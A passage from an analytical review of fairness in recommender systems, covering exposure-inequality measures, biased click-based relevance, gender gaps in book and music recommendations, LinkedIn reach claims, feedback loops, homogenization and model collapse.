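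Replacing each provider's exposure with its group's average and recalculating gives the part of the index due to differences between groups. The remainder is due to differences within groups. These are the results for the ten providers with α = 1.

| | Marginalized providers hold 8 and 2 | Marginalized providers hold 20 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Average exposure, marginalized | 5 | 15 |
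| Average exposure, others | 11.25 | 8.75 |
| Generalized entropy, total | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Part between groups | 0.037 (8%) | 0.028 (6%) |
| Part within groups | 0.428 (92%) | 0.437 (94%) |

The split is more informative than the Gini index, but it doesn't show which group gets more exposure on average. The between-group part is similar in both columns, even though the marginalized providers' average exposure is less than half that of the other providers in one column and much higher than theirs in the other. An auditor therefore has to report the group averages as well.

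Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the index in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* to compare eight methods for making exposure fairer. They tuned the methods to similar accuracy and tested them with two recommenders on data about computer games, video game products and beer. The ranking of the methods often changed with α. These are the results for two methods on the beer data with one recommender, where lower numbers mean more equal exposure for breweries.

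| Measure | FairRec | ElasticRank |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GEI, α = 0 | 0.89 | 1.22 |
| GEI, α = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| GEI, α = 1 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| GEI, α = 2 | 1.95 | 1.56 |

FairRec is better if the main concern is breweries with almost no exposure, and ElasticRank is better if it is a few breweries dominating. An engineer who looked only at the Gini index would choose FairRec and miss this tradeoff.

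Li and colleagues also split the total inequality into parts within and between groups of providers. Most of it was usually within groups when they grouped providers by catalogue size, but the part between groups was often much larger when they grouped them by past interactions per item, especially for computer games. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a recommender separate targets for exposure between and within groups.

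None of the groups in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* is a social group, so its results are not direct evidence about marginalized providers. The researchers also merged providers with fewer than ten items into a single artificial provider, which hides many small providers. On the beer data, this combined 614 breweries and left 637 providers in total. The formula for α = 0 is undefined for providers with no exposure, so the researchers added a tiny constant to every exposure. Changing the size of that constant reversed the order of two methods in one test.

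### When past clicks measure merit

Three of the five standards compare an item's exposure with its relevance, and priority to the worst off requires an estimate of what benefits users. Much of the evidence for relevance and benefit comes from clicks and plays, which depend on exposure.

Suppose two songs are equally good, and 60% of the people who notice either one play it. Song A is always in first place, where everyone notices it. Song B is always in fourth, where 43% do. Out of 100 listeners, 60 play A and 26 play B. If the service treats plays as merit, A appears 2.3 times as good as B. A also gets 2.3 times as much exposure, so the service passes a test of whether exposure is proportional to merit. It would also pass if the songs swapped places. The test can't detect the unfairness because the difference in plays comes entirely from the difference in exposure.

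The usual correction divides the share of people who played an item by the share who noticed it. For B, 26% divided by 43% gives its true relevance, 60%. But if only 20% of people look at fourth place and the service assumes 43%, only 12% play B, and its estimated relevance falls to 28%. The correction can't estimate the relevance of an item that the service has never shown, because the item has no plays and no exposure, and zero divided by zero is undefined.

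*The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega, 2023) sets out five criteria that relevance scores should meet before anyone uses them to measure what items deserve: credibility, consistency, stability, comparability and availability. In simulations of ranking systems with artificial and real data, scores based on clicks failed on availability, because users give feedback only on items near the top. They also failed on comparability, because a score twice as high did not reliably mean twice the relevance. These failures distorted the measurement of fairness more in some datasets than in others.

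Even a perfect correction for position would leave the users' own prejudices in the data. Singh and Joachims acknowledge that the men's small lead in the job example might exist only because 3% of employers are biased against women. Proportional exposure would then remove most of the women's disadvantage, but the rest would still count as deserved.

Balagopalan and colleagues also question whether relevance is the right way to define merit. Search engineers developed it to measure what is useful to the person searching. An employer may want an applicant who will stay for years, while the applicant wants to be seen by employers likely to make an offer, so a score designed for one purpose can be wrong for the other. Services could ask people to judge relevance directly instead of inferring it from clicks, but this costs too much for a large catalogue, and outside judges struggle to know what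 another person would find relevant.

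## Which creators and sellers lose exposure

To check whether marginalized providers get less exposure than users' interest in them justifies, researchers need to know which providers belong to marginalized groups. Catalogues of books and songs rarely include this information. Gender is the easiest trait to look up, so most of the evidence is about women.

### Authors

Ekstrand and Kluver (2019), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, measured women's share of books in a library catalogue, in readers' histories and in the output of common algorithms. They took authors' genders from a directory that pools records from libraries around the world. They matched authors by name, and accepted a gender only if no record under that name gave a different one. They rejected software that guesses gender from names or faces, because it relies on stereotypes. But the directory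 listed only "male", "female" and "unknown", so it left out or misgendered non-binary authors. On GoodReads, a social network for readers, they found the author's gender for only about 35% of books.

Women wrote 22.7% of the Library of Congress books whose author's gender was known. The table shows the share of books by women in three collections of reading data, and in the 50 books that each algorithm recommended to each of 1,000 readers. These algorithms learned from which books people had read or rated, but not from how many stars they gave.

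| Women's share of books by authors of known gender | Amazon | BookCrossing | GoodReads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books in the collection | 30.6% | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| All readers' interactions | 38.9% | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Average reader's history | 39.4% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| Recommended by matrix factorization | 39.8% | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| Recommended by Bayesian personalized ranking | 38.3% | 42.5% | 44.6% |
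| Recommended from similar books | 36.5% | 45.4% | 49.1% |
| Recommended from similar users | 40.1% | 39.3% | 42.2% |
| Most popular books for everyone | 48.6% | 39.0% | 42.4% |

Women's share of the recommendations was higher than their share of the average reader's history in five of the twelve results for personalized algorithms and lower in the other seven. The difference was never more than 4.5 percentage points. Recommending from similar books raised women's share on two sites and lowered it on the third. On Amazon, recommending the most popular books to everyone would have given women a larger share than any personalized algorithm did, so popularity bias doesn't always reduce their exposure.

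Women fared worse when the algorithms learned from star ratings, and their share fell in seven of eight cases. The largest drops were from 41.2% to 28.6% on BookCrossing, with matrix factorization, and from 45.3% to 36.4% on GoodReads, with an algorithm based on similar users. But a bookseller would be unlikely to use either algorithm, because both recommended very poorly. The first recommended only 69 different books in 50,000 recommendations. The second was tested on how high it ranked a hidden book, and got less than a thousandth of its counterpart's score in the table.

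If readers' histories fairly measure their interest, the better algorithms did not consistently reduce women authors' exposure further. Most of these algorithms also recommended more books by women to people who had read more of them. But histories also reflect what publishers chose to print and promote, and Ekstrand and Kluver do not say what share of recommendations should go to books by women. They also counted the books by women in each list without weighting them by position, so a list with men in the top half and women in the bottom half would count as balanced.

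### Musicians

The gap is larger in music. In *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020), Shakespeare, Porcaro and colleagues studied two collections of Last.fm listening records. They looked up artists' genders in MusicBrainz, an open music encyclopedia, and classified each band by the majority of its members. They could identify a gender for 27% of the artists in one collection and 31% in the other. Women made up between 17% and 18% of these artists in both collections, but only 15.8% and 13.0% of the most-played fifth. For about four in five listeners, men made up at least 80% of the artists in their listening history.

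All four algorithms that Shakespeare and colleagues tested gave male artists a larger share of recommendations than they had in listeners' histories. Recommending the most popular artists to everyone widened the gap most, while matrix factorization and a method based on similar users widened it least. The researchers report relative changes, which are larger for the smaller group. If women's share falls from 20% to 16%, it drops by 20%, while men's share rises from 80% to 84%, an increase of only 5%.

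They then repeated the test using only listeners for whom women made up more than 60% of the artists they played. There were just 100 of these listeners in one sample and 400 in the other. For them, the algorithms increased women's share at men's expense. The algorithms therefore seem to have favoured whichever gender dominated the data, which in the real data was men.

The size of the effect on a live service is uncertain. The researchers hid ten artists from each listener's history and had the algorithms recommend five of those ten. Daniil and colleagues showed that restricting a test in this way can create much of the popularity bias that appears in its results.

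### Recommending people

Social networks also recommend people to follow, and these recommendations depend on who already follows whom. Homophily, the tendency to connect with similar people, can make a minority either less or more visible.

Suppose a network has 900 people in a majority group and 100 in a minority group, everyone follows ten others, and people within each group are equally popular. To recommend someone to a user, the system picks a random person the user follows, then recommends a random person whom that person follows.

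| | Minority's follows that stay in the minority | Majority's follows that go to the minority | Follows from majority to minority | Follows from minority to majority | Minority's share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 10% | 10% | 900 | 900 | 10.0% |
| Minority prefers its own | 50% | 10% | 900 | 500 | 15.6% |
| Minority follows only the majority | 0% | 10% | 900 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
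| Both prefer their own | 50% | 2% | 180 | 500 | 5.3% |

In the last row, a minority user's recommendation is another minority member 26% of the time. This is the sum of 0.5 × 0.5 through someone in the minority and 0.5 × 0.02 through someone in the majority. For a majority user, the figure is 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 3%. Weighted by group size, the average is 5.3%, just over half of the minority's share of the population.

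In this model, the minority gets more than 10% of recommendations exactly when more follows run from the majority to the minority than the other way. A close-knit minority does well if outsiders also follow it, because a chain of follows that reaches the group tends to stay there. If the majority ignores it, the group almost disappears from the majority's recommendations.

In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) simulated repeated recommendations on networks adapted from Tuenti, a Spanish social network. A minority got more than its share of exposure when its members linked mainly to each other, and less when they linked mainly to the majority. The minority also did well in a network where 90% of each group's links stayed within the group. But most of the benefit went to a few people. In the network with the smallest minority, the most-followed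 1% soon received over three quarters of the exposure.

*Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict this. It tested five recommenders on artificial networks with a 30% minority, and measured the minority's share of the most prominent tenth of users. When both groups had an equally strong preference for their own members, three of the recommenders made the minority less prominent, including one based on Twitter's "Who to follow".

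Much of the difference may come from how each model defines an equal preference. In Ferrara and colleagues' model, people in both groups are four times as likely to follow someone in their own group as an equally popular person in the other. Majority members are easier to come across, so if everyone starts out equally popular, only 63% of the minority's follows stay within the group, compared with 90% of the majority's. Per 100 follows in the whole network, about 11 go from the minority to the majority and 7 go the other way. In the network where Fabbri and colleagues found a benefit, 3 would go from the minority to the majority and 7 the other way if the groups were equally active. The condition from the small example therefore predicts both results.

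The three recommenders were especially harmful when both groups preferred to follow the *other* group. This preference makes a minority prominent at first, because many majority users follow it. But a majority user's friends of friends are then often in the majority too, so the recommendations steer majority users back to each other.

These results are about statistical minorities. The original Tuenti data, for instance, were split at age 16. To apply the results to a marginalized group, researchers would have to measure who follows whom on the platform in question.

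### What creators report

Many marginalized creators believe that platforms suppress their posts. Fedorova and colleagues describe research by Karizat and others in which TikTok users held this belief, and some deliberately interacted with posts they thought the algorithm was suppressing. Similar campaigns have supported Black Lives Matter and marginalized authors. When Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 people, 32 said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw.

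These reports are good evidence of what creators experience but weak evidence of its cause. Creators can see their own reach, but not the reach that a similar creator from another group would have had. Reach can also fall for all creators at once. LinkedIn reported in 2025 that posting had risen by 15% in a year. If people viewed the same total number of posts, the increase alone would cut the average post's reach by 13%.

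In November 2025, some women on LinkedIn changed the gender on their profiles to male and reported large increases in reach. *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?* (Davis, 2025) describes several cases. The campaign began when two entrepreneurs, Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, asked two men to publish the same posts as they did. The women had more than 150,000 followers between them and the men around 9,400. Gallop's post reached 801 people, while one man's copy reached 10,408. Another founder, Marilynn Joyner, said she changed only her gender setting and saw her reach rise 238% within a day.

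Most of these tests changed more than one thing. Megan Cornish, whose reach quadrupled, had also used a chatbot to rewrite her profile and posts in a more "male coded" style, according to GlobeSt's *Women Rethink How to Be Seen on LinkedIn* (2026). Another woman told Davis that she had written more directly while posing as a man. Some participants were posting after a long break, and the campaign itself was a popular topic.

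Chance could also produce many such stories. Suppose each member's posts reach 1,000 people in half the weeks and 3,000 in the other half, at random. If 100 women change their gender setting after a low week, about 50 will see their reach triple the next week even if the setting has no effect. None will see their reach fall, and those whose reach tripled are the most likely to tell others. A better test would recruit many women, choose half at random to change the setting, and have everyone otherwise post as usual.

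LinkedIn denied that its systems use age, race or gender to decide which posts people see. Its head of responsible AI, Sakshi Jain, said in a statement quoted in Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?* that staff had tested a number of the posts and found that gender had not influenced their distribution. The gender setting may well have had no effect, but a system that ignores it could still favour writing styles or topics that are more common among men.

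### Controlled tests and outside audits

*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of indirect effect with 10,000 Twitter posts by 1,000 people who had reported their gender, race and other characteristics in a survey. Three language models repeatedly chose 10 posts out of 100. One condition gave them only the text. Others added likes and follower counts, and then the author's demographic details.

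When all three models were given only the text of posts, Black authors' share of the selected posts was 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points lower than their share of the rejected ones. For authors aged 65 or older, the share was 3.5 points higher among selected posts. Two of the models favoured men and the third slightly favoured women. Asking for controversial posts raised men's share by 11.5 points, while asking for popular or engaging ones hardly affected it.

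The models' preference for posts about news and social issues explains much of the difference between groups. These made up 48.7% of posts by people aged 65 or older but only 15.3% of posts by those aged 18 to 24. After the researchers adjusted for topic, length, tone and similar features, the gap for Black authors remained statistically significant for only one model. Adding likes and follower counts generally widened the gaps between groups, and adding the authors' demographic details then changed little.

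So a recommender can disadvantage Black authors even if its only information about race is what the text might reveal. The experiment does not show how large the effect is on a real feed, which would also adapt to each reader, or whether readers would have preferred the posts that the models passed over. If they would have, those authors are getting less exposure than readers' interest in them justifies, but if readers also prefer news, the models may be responding to readers' taste.

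Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, studied identical posts by different people on Bluesky, a social network that lets users run their own feeds. They found 64,853 sets of these posts competing for places in the same feed at about the same time. In a third of the sets, one copy made the top 50 and another didn't. When an author new to a feed competed against one whose posts had appeared there before, the newcomer's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Even when newcomers had more followers than their rival, their copy ranked lower 74% of the time.

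This rules out differences in the text as an explanation, which the LinkedIn tests mostly could not do. But Wang and Singhal had no demographic data, and some feeds may deliberately favour certain authors. The result would matter for marginalized creators if they are more often newcomers or if feeds excluded them in the past.

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues audited the tool that recruiters use to find candidates on LinkedIn. They collected rankings of around 26,000 people without the company's help. They found too few members of minority groups near the top of many searches. Some groups' positions also changed more from day to day, so a recruiter is less likely to find the same person again.

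LinkedIn said in 2019 that it was already correcting these rankings for gender. If women are 30% of the candidates for a search, its rule requires exactly three women in the top ten and seven or eight in the top 25. But such a rule gives small groups little protection, because rounding allows a group that makes up 3% of candidates to be absent from the first 33 places. Behzad and colleagues note that some disparities near the top may be impossible to eliminate. They also had to infer gender, mostly from first names, though the results matched hand labels for 95% of the 5,700 profiles they checked.

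Platforms can give auditors better data than this. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes software that let outside auditors query 70 million LinkedIn feed-ranking events without seeing any individual's record. They asked about industries and job advertisements. Auditors could use the same method to compare exposure by gender or race if the platform had reliable data on those traits.

### Three causes that look alike

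A creator whose posts reach few people usually can't tell which of three causes is responsible. One is statistical skew, in which the system favours topics, styles or histories that are less common in the creator's group. Another is a deliberate moderation rule, such as TikTok's past limits on the reach of disabled users' videos. The third is audience prejudice, in which people ignore a post because of who made it.

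Suppose an auditor publishes the same post from two new accounts that differ only in their names and photographs, which suggest different groups. Each cause would produce a different pattern for the account that appears to belong to the marginalized group.

| Cause | Views before anyone has responded | Responses per view |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical skew from style or history | Same as the other account | Same |
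| Rule limiting the group's reach | Lower | Same |
| Audience prejudice | Same | Lower |

Statistical skew produces no gap here because the accounts have the same style and history. It would produce one between real accounts that differ in style and history, and that gap would shrink when researchers compared similar accounts, as it did in Pagan and colleagues' experiment. Another sign of statistical skew is that it reverses when the imbalance in the data is reversed, as it did in Shakespeare and colleagues' work.

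The middle row is harder to interpret because a system that infers someone's group from their name and lowers their rank would produce the same pattern as a written rule. An auditor would need internal policies or moderation records to tell the two apart. This test would also miss a rule that targets certain words, even if one group uses those words much more often, because the rule would limit both accounts equally.

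Audience prejudice is difficult to separate from other causes of lost exposure because the system learns from it. If people respond less to a post from a Black creator than to the same post from a non-Black creator, the system will predict less interest in the Black creator's next post and show it to fewer people. The responses are then part of the data, where the prejudice looks like statistical skew. An auditor therefore has to measure responses to both accounts from the start, with each getting the same number of views in similar positions.

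Evidence of prejudice among audiences is mostly indirect. Shakespeare and colleagues cite a survey of young Australians whose musical preferences showed gender bias. *Who Belongs Together?* (2026) summarizes a study of followers, lists and retweets on Twitter, in which people perceived as women were at a disadvantage among the most visible accounts. In both cases, people's choices could also reflect genre, publicity or what was already popular.

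A lack of data limits research on race. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity, according to Behzad and colleagues. Pagan and colleagues had survey answers, but only 17 of their 1,000 authors were Asian.

None of these studies measures exposure by disability or language, or compares marketplace sellers from different social groups. A petition, *Calling for Fair Visibility for All on LinkedIn*, alleges that disabled people and non-native English speakers are among those affected. Total reach would be a poor measure of exposure for small languages, because few people can read them. If a post in a language that 1,000 members read reaches 400 of them, and an English post reaches 4,000 of a million English readers, the English post has ten times the audience but reaches only 0.4% of the people who could read it, compared with 40% for the other post.

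## Feedback loops and homogenization

Step 3 of the argument is that popularity bias, feedback loops and homogenization widen the gap between atypical people and everyone else. The three often appear together, but each can occur without the others. A music service that trains its recommender once and never updates it can keep recommending hits to lute listeners for years, which is popularity bias without a feedback loop. A feedback loop worked against popularity bias when it lifted *Touching the Void* out of the long tail. A service that recommended the same five obscure pieces to everyone would make its listeners more alike without favouring popular music. *Recent Advances in Diversified Recommendation* (2019) uses a similar case to show that each user's list can be varied even if the system recommends only five items in total.

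### When a loop widens a gap

Suppose minority musicians get 20% of the plays on a service, which gives them odds of 0.25 (20 to 80). Each month the service sets the odds of recommending their music equal to last month's odds raised to a power, and listeners play whatever it recommends. The power represents how strongly the system favors music that already gets more plays. A system that recommends music in proportion to past plays has a power of 1. The power is above 1 if the system reserves the best positions for the most-played music, and below 1 if it gives little-played music extra recommendations.

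With a power of 1.2, the odds in the first month are 0.25^1.2, or 0.19, which is a share of 16%. The table shows the minority's share of recommendations as the loop continues.

| | Start | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power 0.8 | 20% | 25% | 29% | 33% | 46% |
| Power 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Power 1.2 | 20% | 16% | 12% | 8% | 0.02% |
| Power 1.2, earlier plays kept | 20% | 16% | 14% | 13% | 9% |

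All four rows have a feedback loop, but the minority's share shrinks only when the power is above 1. At a power of 1, the loop preserves the minority's starting share. If 20% was already too low because of past exclusion, the loop perpetuates that injustice without making it worse.

In the last row, the service learns from all plays since the start instead of only last month's, and each month adds as many plays as the original dataset contained. Keeping the old data slows the decline a great deal but doesn't stop it.

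*Quantifying the Effects of Recommendation Systems* (Chong and Abeliuk, 2020) applies a similar formula to real ratings of 100 jokes. One of its recommenders chose each joke with a probability proportional to its average rating, and another squared the average first. Of the methods the paper compares, squaring the average ratings and retraining after every 100 recommendations spread recommendations most unevenly. This loop is milder than the invented one in one respect, because people's real ratings went back into the data, so a joke's average rating didn't rise just because it was shown more often.

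### Who lost most in the early simulations

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users who each chose one item per round from a growing catalogue. To measure homogenization, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. They compared the result with that of an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes, because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same items.

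When the recommenders trained only once, users became slightly too similar for a while and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When the recommenders retrained every round, all except the one that recommended at random made users more similar than the ideal, and the excess kept growing without making users better off. Matrix factorization and content-based filtering made users about equally similar, but matrix factorization concentrated their choices on fewer items, so the degree of homogenization doesn't determine how concentrated consumption becomes.

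The users who got the least benefit, relative to ideal recommendations, had generally become most like their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues suggest that the system's compressed description of tastes may fit these users poorly. But the finding is only a correlation, and the simulated users have tastes but no social position.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) compared social groups in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*. Starting with the MovieLens ratings, they recommended films to every user and added some of those films to each user's record, then repeated this 20 times. The average popularity of the recommended films rose with all three algorithms.

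In their explanation, adding K recommended films to a record of D ratings raises the record's average popularity by Kθ/(D + K), where θ is how much more popular the recommended films are, on average, than those already in the record. The next recommendations then start from that higher average. The derivation assumes θ is always positive, so it shows how a loop spreads an existing popularity bias but not that every recommender has one.

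The feedback loop affected women, who had supplied only a quarter of the ratings, more than men. The mix of genres in women's records moved further from its starting point than the mix in men's records did. It also moved towards the original average for all users, while men's moved slightly away from it. The difference between women's and men's records shrank sharply.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the simulated users chose films by their position in the list, so a woman could not refuse recommended films she disliked. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the record of women's tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. Second, women had rated fewer films each (144 on average, against 174 for men), so adding the same number of films changes their records more. Some of the gap may therefore come from short records, which would also affect men who had rated few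 films.

### Longer simulations

More recent studies use longer loops and newer algorithms. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach ran eight personalized algorithms for 50 rounds on four datasets of films, music and products. In each round, every user picked one item at random from a list of 30 and usually rated it highly. Almost every algorithm concentrated recommendations on fewer items over time. The main exception was a neural network that steadily increased variety on the smallest dataset.

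The algorithms differed a lot in how strongly they favoured popular items. On the larger film dataset and the product dataset, the matrix factorization method iALS, which became the most accurate in the long run, mostly avoided blockbusters but almost never recommended very obscure items.

Holzleitner and colleagues describe a simulation by Akpinar and others of systems that recommend people to connect with, though they did not compare demographic groups themselves. In the simulation, the male majority's advantage grew, and minority groups remained at a disadvantage in the long run even with fairness rules in place. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) explains more generally that a one-time correction may fail because the loop keeps running and can bring the disparity back.

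All of these simulations depend on assumptions about how people respond to recommendations. If simulated users accept whatever they are shown, the feedback loop will be stronger than it is among people who ignore bad suggestions or find music through friends.

### More variety for each person, less across people

A recommender can broaden what each person consumes while making everyone's choices more alike. The best-known version of this result is from Fleder and Hosanagar (2009). For example, four listeners might each play a single, different song before the service introduces them all to songs A and B.

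| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Listener 1 | A | A, B |
| Listener 2 | B | A, B |
| Listener 3 | C | A, B, C |
| Listener 4 | D | A, B, D |
| Average songs per listener | 1 | 2.5 |
| Share of plays for A and B | 50% | 80% |
| Share of plays for C and D | 50% | 20% |

Every listener now hears more music and still plays everything they played before. Songs C and D have as many plays as before, but their share has fallen from 50% to 20%. If the service pays musicians from a fixed pool according to their share of plays, the makers of C and D earn much less. A recommender that learns from these plays will also treat C and D as more obscure than before.

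Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, tested the idea by simulating two years of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening. They varied how often users followed the recommendations, from never to always, and retrained eight algorithms every month. On Last.fm, users who relied more on recommendations spread their listening more evenly over the artists they played. On Amazon, more reliance generally made purchases across the whole store more concentrated. With one algorithm, the Gini index of purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. When users followed this algorithm 80% of the time instead of 20%, the most popular item, coffee, gained 36% more purchases, while electrical outlets lost 86%.

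Barlacchi and colleagues argue that the gain in individual variety is an illusion, because each person's consumption became less even over the months, however much they relied on recommendations. But consumption also became less even when the simulated users ignored all recommendations, so recommendations can't be the only cause. When these users chose for themselves, 80% of the items they considered were either generally popular or things they already consumed often, which would probably narrow anyone's consumption over time. The Gini index also measures only how evenly people spread their consumption. With one algorithm on Last.fm, for example, users' listening became more even mainly because they redistributed it among artists they already played.

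Experiments with real customers give mixed results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes two studies by Matt and others that randomly assigned different recommenders to visitors of an online music store. In the first study, every method except content-based filtering increased the diversity of sales. In the second, collaborative filtering reduced diversity across the store, random recommendations increased it, and the other methods had no clear effect.

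A much larger experiment at Netflix found that improvements to the recommender moved viewing from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed data on 8.6 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as engineers released it. The improvements also increased total viewing, but had minimal effect on the least popular titles.

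Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, explain this with a model in which the system recommends popular titles when it can't predict what someone wants. Better algorithms can learn from less data. This helps titles of middling popularity most, because they have enough data and enough potential viewers. Blockbusters gain little because the system can already predict who likes them, and the most obscure titles gain little because they still have too little data and too few potential viewers.

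The experiment is good evidence that better recommenders need not concentrate viewing on the biggest hits. But the improvements barely reached people with very unusual tastes or creators in the far tail. The experiment compared a newer recommender with an older one over two months, so it can't show what a feedback loop does over many years or what people would watch without recommendations.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a model of viewers' choices to estimate how concentration would change if Netflix switched to other recommendation methods. On an index that gives extra weight to the largest titles, concentration would be 37.5% higher with matrix factorization and 42.5% higher with recommendations based on popularity. The Gini index would change by only +1.1% and −0.1%. Random recommendations would lower the first index by just 0.7% and the Gini index by just 2.5%,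 which suggests that most of the concentration on Netflix comes from something other than its current recommender, such as what people already want to watch.

### How much of an early lead is luck?

Cumulative advantage is the tendency of an early lead to bring further gains. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested it in 2006 with about 14,000 visitors to a music website, who could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors could not see other people's choices. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" and showed them how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Showing the download counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, because different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but chance had a large effect on the rest.

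This is a serious objection to step 3. Suppose two equally good songs start with one play each, and each new listener picks a song with probability equal to its share of past plays. In the long run, the first song's share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. One time in five, one of the songs ends up with more than 90% of the plays. This is very unfair to the losing musician, but it favours neither song in advance. If half of the songs are by women, women have the same chance of benefiting as men.

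The same holds for groups. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) simulates a platform that starts with 496 users from one group and 504 from another. Each new user joins a group with a probability equal to that group's current share. Either group may end up larger, but the loop has no initial bias to amplify. Cumulative advantage therefore systematically disadvantages a group only if the group starts behind, or if the system or its audience treats it differently.

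Both conditions are plausible for marginalized creators. They may start behind because publishers or labels excluded them in the past, and a loop with a power above 1 then widens the gap. Different treatment can have a large effect even at a power of 1. Suppose two groups of musicians start with equal shares, but listeners are 10% less likely to play a recommended song by someone from the marginalized group. That group would get 47% of plays if the service always recommended both groups equally, but its share falls to 26% after ten months if the service bases each month's recommendations on the previous month's plays.

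Feedback can also amplify a chance lead. If one of two equal groups happens to get 51% of the plays and the power is 1.2, it will have 56% after ten months and 82% after twenty. An auditor would then find a large gap even though nobody treated the groups differently at the start. The losing group may still reasonably complain that the system turned an accident into a lasting disadvantage. But to show that such systems tend to harm marginalized groups, researchers would need evidence that these groups lose on many services, or evidence about how the gap began.

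### When every service fails the same people

Homogenization usually refers to what people consume, but it can also refer to the decisions made about them. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use "outcome homogenization" for cases where the same individuals or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They worry that this becomes more likely when organizations share training data or models.

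Homogenization can shut people out even without a feedback loop or popularity bias. Suppose five recruitment sites each overlook 10% of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will overlook the same suitable applicant only once in 100,000 cases. If they all use the same model, this happens to one in ten. Each site's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any single site would not reveal the difference.

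Bommasani and colleagues tested this on standard fairness datasets, not recommendation data. When systems shared training data, they were reliably more likely to all fail the same people. Sharing a large general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how engineers adapted it to each task. The effects were generally stronger for individuals than for demographic groups. The people whom every system fails may therefore be unusual in ways that have little to do with their race or gender, much as atypical users may not be marginalized.

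Outcome homogenization removes one remedy for bad service. A lute listener can leave an app that doesn't work for them, but leaving helps only if another app makes different mistakes.

### Models that learn from model output

Generative models, which produce text or images, can also form a feedback loop if developers train new models on the output of older ones. Suppose 1% of texts are in a rare style, and each text a model writes has a 1% chance of being in that style. If the model writes 100 texts, there is a 37% chance that none will be in the rare style, and a new model trained only on those texts could not learn it. For a style that makes up 20% of texts, the chance of disappearing in one round is about one in five billion. Each style keeps its share on average, but rare styles are far more likely to disappear, so the loop can be worse for small minorities even when the copying is unbiased.

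Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse, but they disagree about what the term means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, including a rise in average error, a loss of all variety and the disappearance of rare examples.

Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that marginalized communities are among the first things LLMs lose. Generative models tend to reproduce the dominant patterns in their training data and drop the rest, including those of minoritized people. In an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, Rios-Sialer asked for a love story about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when the story began by referring to a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes still made the nurse a woman.

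The experiment shows a model converging on a common pattern, but it doesn't show that training on model output caused the convergence. The broader claim also depends on step 1, though the tail of a text collection contains chess notation and sailing slang as well as the writing of persecuted minorities. Rios-Sialer makes the weaker, more plausible claim that many long tails come from structural inequity. Loss of variety also isn't always bad. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, points out that answers to factual questions should converge, but that convergence becomes erasure when a model represents human populations.

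Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the more alarming predictions of model collapse depend on discarding real data. Many early studies trained each new model only on the output of the previous one, but developers don't discard all existing data after training a model. If synthetic data accumulate alongside real data, the average error levels off instead of growing without limit. Total collapse would also be extremely slow with realistic amounts of data. In one simple model, developers could train trillions of successive models before noticing it begin.

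This is a good reply to the claim that future models will become useless, but a weaker one to the claim about minorities, because a model with a low average error can still make large errors on rare cases. Schaeffer and colleagues say that researchers had not yet worked out how keeping old data affects other kinds of collapse. They expect models to lose some of the tail, though they don't know how much or how fast, and they note that subgroups often bear a disproportionate share of the harm.

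Keeping the real data may also fail if developers select synthetic data in a biased way. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, study this with bell curves. Each new model learns the centre and spread of its training data and then produces n new points. If these points replace the old data, the spread eventually shrinks to nothing. If they are added to the old data, the expected variance (the square of the spread) settles at

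sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

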